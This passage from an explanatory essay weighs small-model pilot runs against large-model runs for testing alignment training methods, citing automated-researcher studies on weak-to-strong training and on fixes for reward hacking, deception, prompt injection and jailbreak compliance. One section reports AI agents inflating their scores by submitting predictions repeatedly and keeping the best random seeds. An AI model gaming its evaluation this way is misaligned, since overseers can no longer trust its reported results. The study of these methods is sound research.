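The table applies this with s = 2 points at every model size. Each row uses the compute of one 70B run per method.

| Model (own arithmetic) | Runs per method, fine-tuning only | Standard error (points) | Runs per method, pretraining included | Standard error (points) |
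|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1B | 70 | 0.3 | 4,900 | 0.04 |

A real improvement of 3 points is hard to tell from chance with one 70B run per method, but obvious with 70 runs of a 1B model. A single run per method also gives the researcher no estimate of how much the result might vary.

Small runs measure a method's effect on a 1B model, which may differ from its effect on a 70B one. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of this difference. With one 70B run per method, the variance is 8 and the difference is zero. With 70 runs at 1B, the variance is 0.1. The small runs therefore give the better estimate as long as the effects at the two sizes differ by less than about 2.8 points. If the budget allows five 70B runs per method, that limit falls to about 1.3 points. A larger budget favours the large model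 because repeating runs reduces random variation but not the difference between sizes.

The early runs also provide most of the benefit of repetition. Ten runs per method at 1B already reduce the standard error to 0.9. The researcher could then run each method eight times at 7B to see whether the effect changes with size, using 66 of the 70 units of compute in total.

Small-model runs take little compute, so researchers can also use them to test more methods, but luck then tends to inflate the best score. If 150 methods were equally good and each had one run, the best score would be about 5 points above the average by luck alone (own arithmetic, again with s = 2). Researchers therefore need to rerun the top method before trusting its score. Extra runs also don't make up for a short test. If every run uses the same 200 questions, the result may still depend on which questions the researcher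 chose.

Small models also let more people do this research. Full training of a 1B model fits in the memory of a single processor, while a 70B model needs at least fourteen 80 GB processors. *Small-to-Large Generalization*, a paper from MIT, stopped at 760M parameters because that was the largest size its academic compute budget allowed.

### From small open models to a production model

Small models make it practical to test hundreds of ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did so in search of better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The team chose them partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

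The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method closed 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, using a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high as a measure of the method's quality. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test scores also guided their search. In extreme cases, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. A second method recovered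 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical post, this method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but another had reached 0.97 and seems not to have been part of the trial.

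Wen and colleagues tried a method that corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own judgments. Before training, it prompts the strong base model to choose the better response, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example. It combines the two sources using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the correction with the student's predictions.

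In an invented example, the teacher prefers response A. It would do so 70% of the time if A were better and 40% of the time if B were better. If the base model gives B a 70% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 43%,

so the label now favours B. If the base model gives each response 50%, the probability for A is 64% and the teacher's choice stands. This is close to what went wrong on Sonnet 4, where the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, because they read only a single-token choice between A and B and didn't let the model reason first.

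The trial shows that a large gain on small models can depend on a condition that nobody checked on the production model. Measuring the base model's preferences on a sample of the new data would have taken very little compute and might have revealed the problem before training. The trial doesn't show that the method failed because the model was larger, since the data and the training system also changed.

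Researchers who use small models to search for methods can also discard good ones. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think these ideas might work on more capable models.

### Fixes that carried over to larger models

Transfer from small models to large ones went better in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 methods for training models with 2B to 7B parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model to generate training data.

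For each behaviour, the team scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. It then used one leading method per behaviour to train a larger model.

| Unwanted behaviour | Distance closed on the small model | Small model | Larger model |
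|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Olmo 3 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 3 7B | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
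| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 3 7B | Phi-4 14B |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |

All ten methods improved the larger model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a separate test, another AI system held conversations designed to provoke each behaviour, and the trained larger models generally behaved better than the untrained ones. Four of the ten transfers were between different model families, which makes it less likely that the fixes relied on a quirk of a single model.

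The larger models were only 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the smaller ones, though, while a 70B model is 35 times the size of a 2B one. Chen and colleagues also carried over only one method per behaviour, so the experiment shows that a fix found on a small model can still help a larger one. It doesn't show that the best method at one size is the best at another.

The fixes may also have harmed other abilities without the team detecting it. The small models' scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows strict instructions, fell for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The team rejected methods that significantly lowered general ability, but with only 200 prompts, their check usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Testing on more prompts would have been more useful here than trying more methods.

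Methods transferred less reliably between benchmarks than between these models. When agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on a second, but widened the gap by 12% on a third. A method piloted on only one benchmark may therefore fail on a larger model for reasons unrelated to the model's size.

Chen and colleagues also ran new searches directly on larger models, optimizing for all ten scores at once. For each of two models, a 32B and a 72B, twelve agents with eight processors each worked for a week. They submitted 341 trained versions of the 32B model and 227 of the 72B. That is about 47 and 71 processor-hours per submission, including idle time, compared with half an hour of training per method on the small models (own arithmetic). In another search, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent tried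 just over 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. These searches show that a developer with enough compute can search on a large model directly, but they don't test whether methods found on small models transfer to large ones.

### Curves, rankings and behaviours

Developers can use a pilot on small models to try to predict a curve of how much performance will change with size or training, a ranking of methods, or whether a behaviour will appear at all. They need the curve to decide whether a larger model is worth its compute. To choose a training method, they need only the ranking, which can be right even when every predicted score is wrong.

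The strongest evidence that small-model results carry over to larger models is for rankings of training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, on each of 25 text collections. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1B model. At 150M parameters, it did for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each 150M run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B run, so ranking all 25 collections this way takes little more than half the compute of one 1B run (own arithmetic).

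*Small-to-Large Generalization* reports similar agreement. The team trained models on ten different datasets and compared how the choice of dataset affected loss on six tests. Results from a 57M model correlated strongly with those from a 760M model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. With a 40M model, the correlation was noticeably weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

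Both studies concern pretraining data and test no model larger than 1B parameters. The earlier comparison of fine-tuning subsets at 1.5B and 7B is closer to alignment, and it also supported using the small model only to discard poor options. Even at a single model size, the order of the top-ranked options can be uninformative. When Chen and colleagues tested four deception methods in conversation, the one with the highest benchmark score was no more honest than one from the middle of the ranking.

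The evidence for fitted curves is weaker because researchers have tested few of them on models well outside the fitted range. Tan and colleagues' prediction for a 72B policy and Khatri and colleagues' forecasts of long runs were accurate, but both concerned mathematics with a verifiable reward. Fitting a curve also requires runs at several sizes or budgets, and this extra compute may not improve the choice of method. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to small models, and none identified the better text collection more reliably than a simple ranking that used the same compute.

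Small-model experiments give the weakest support to predictions about whether a behaviour will appear in a large model. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two very large models, and only WorldPM's 72B reward model improved on every test of correct answers, so a behaviour's absence in a small model is poor evidence that a large one will lack it. Small models can also show problems that larger ones don't. For example, the correction for sycophancy backfired on the 8B PaLM model.

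Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models that already showed the behaviour they wanted to fix. They excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 5%, because such a score might reflect a missing ability rather than a bad tendency. They also warn that some failures may be too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them, and that others may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

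More sensitive measurements may reveal a tendency earlier. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer ranked first, but the probability of that answer can change long before it does. Using probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better text collection more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the 1B model's compute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, the losses of small models tracked those of the larger model even when the small models were no more accurate than random guessing. A researcher could similarly measure how training changes the probability of a harmful answer before the model gives one. Neither study tested this on an alignment failure, so the results are only a reason to keep looking, and a low probability in a small model does not prove safety.

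### Choosing a model size for an experiment

The procedure below is for finding the best of ten methods for reducing an unwanted behaviour in a 70B model. The budget covers four fine-tuning runs at 70B or 280 at 1B, and all the models are already available.

1. Decide what the pilot has to predict. If the question is whether the behaviour exists in the 70B model, test that model directly. This only requires generating and scoring responses, which takes far less compute than training.
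2. Test the untrained 1B and 7B models for the same behaviour, and for any ability the methods rely on. If the 1B model lacks either, start with the smallest model that has both. If only the 70B model does, compare fewer methods on that model.
3. Run the ten methods and an untreated control at 1B, with five seeds each, on several benchmarks. This takes 55 units of compute. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each comparison is about 1.3 points, which is enough to discard clearly worse methods.
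4. Take the best two methods and the control to 7B, with three new seeds each, for another 63 units. Include a benchmark that played no part in the first selection. If the two methods change places or their effects shrink sharply, test an intermediate size before going further.
5. Train the 70B model once with the better method and once with the control, for 140 units. The total is 258, and the remainder can pay for longer tests. One pair of runs can't measure a small improvement, but it can reveal a method that has stopped working or a large new side effect.
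6. If the result has to show how much a still larger model would gain, add more sizes from the same family and predict the largest one before training it. Use the curve for planning only if that prediction is accurate.
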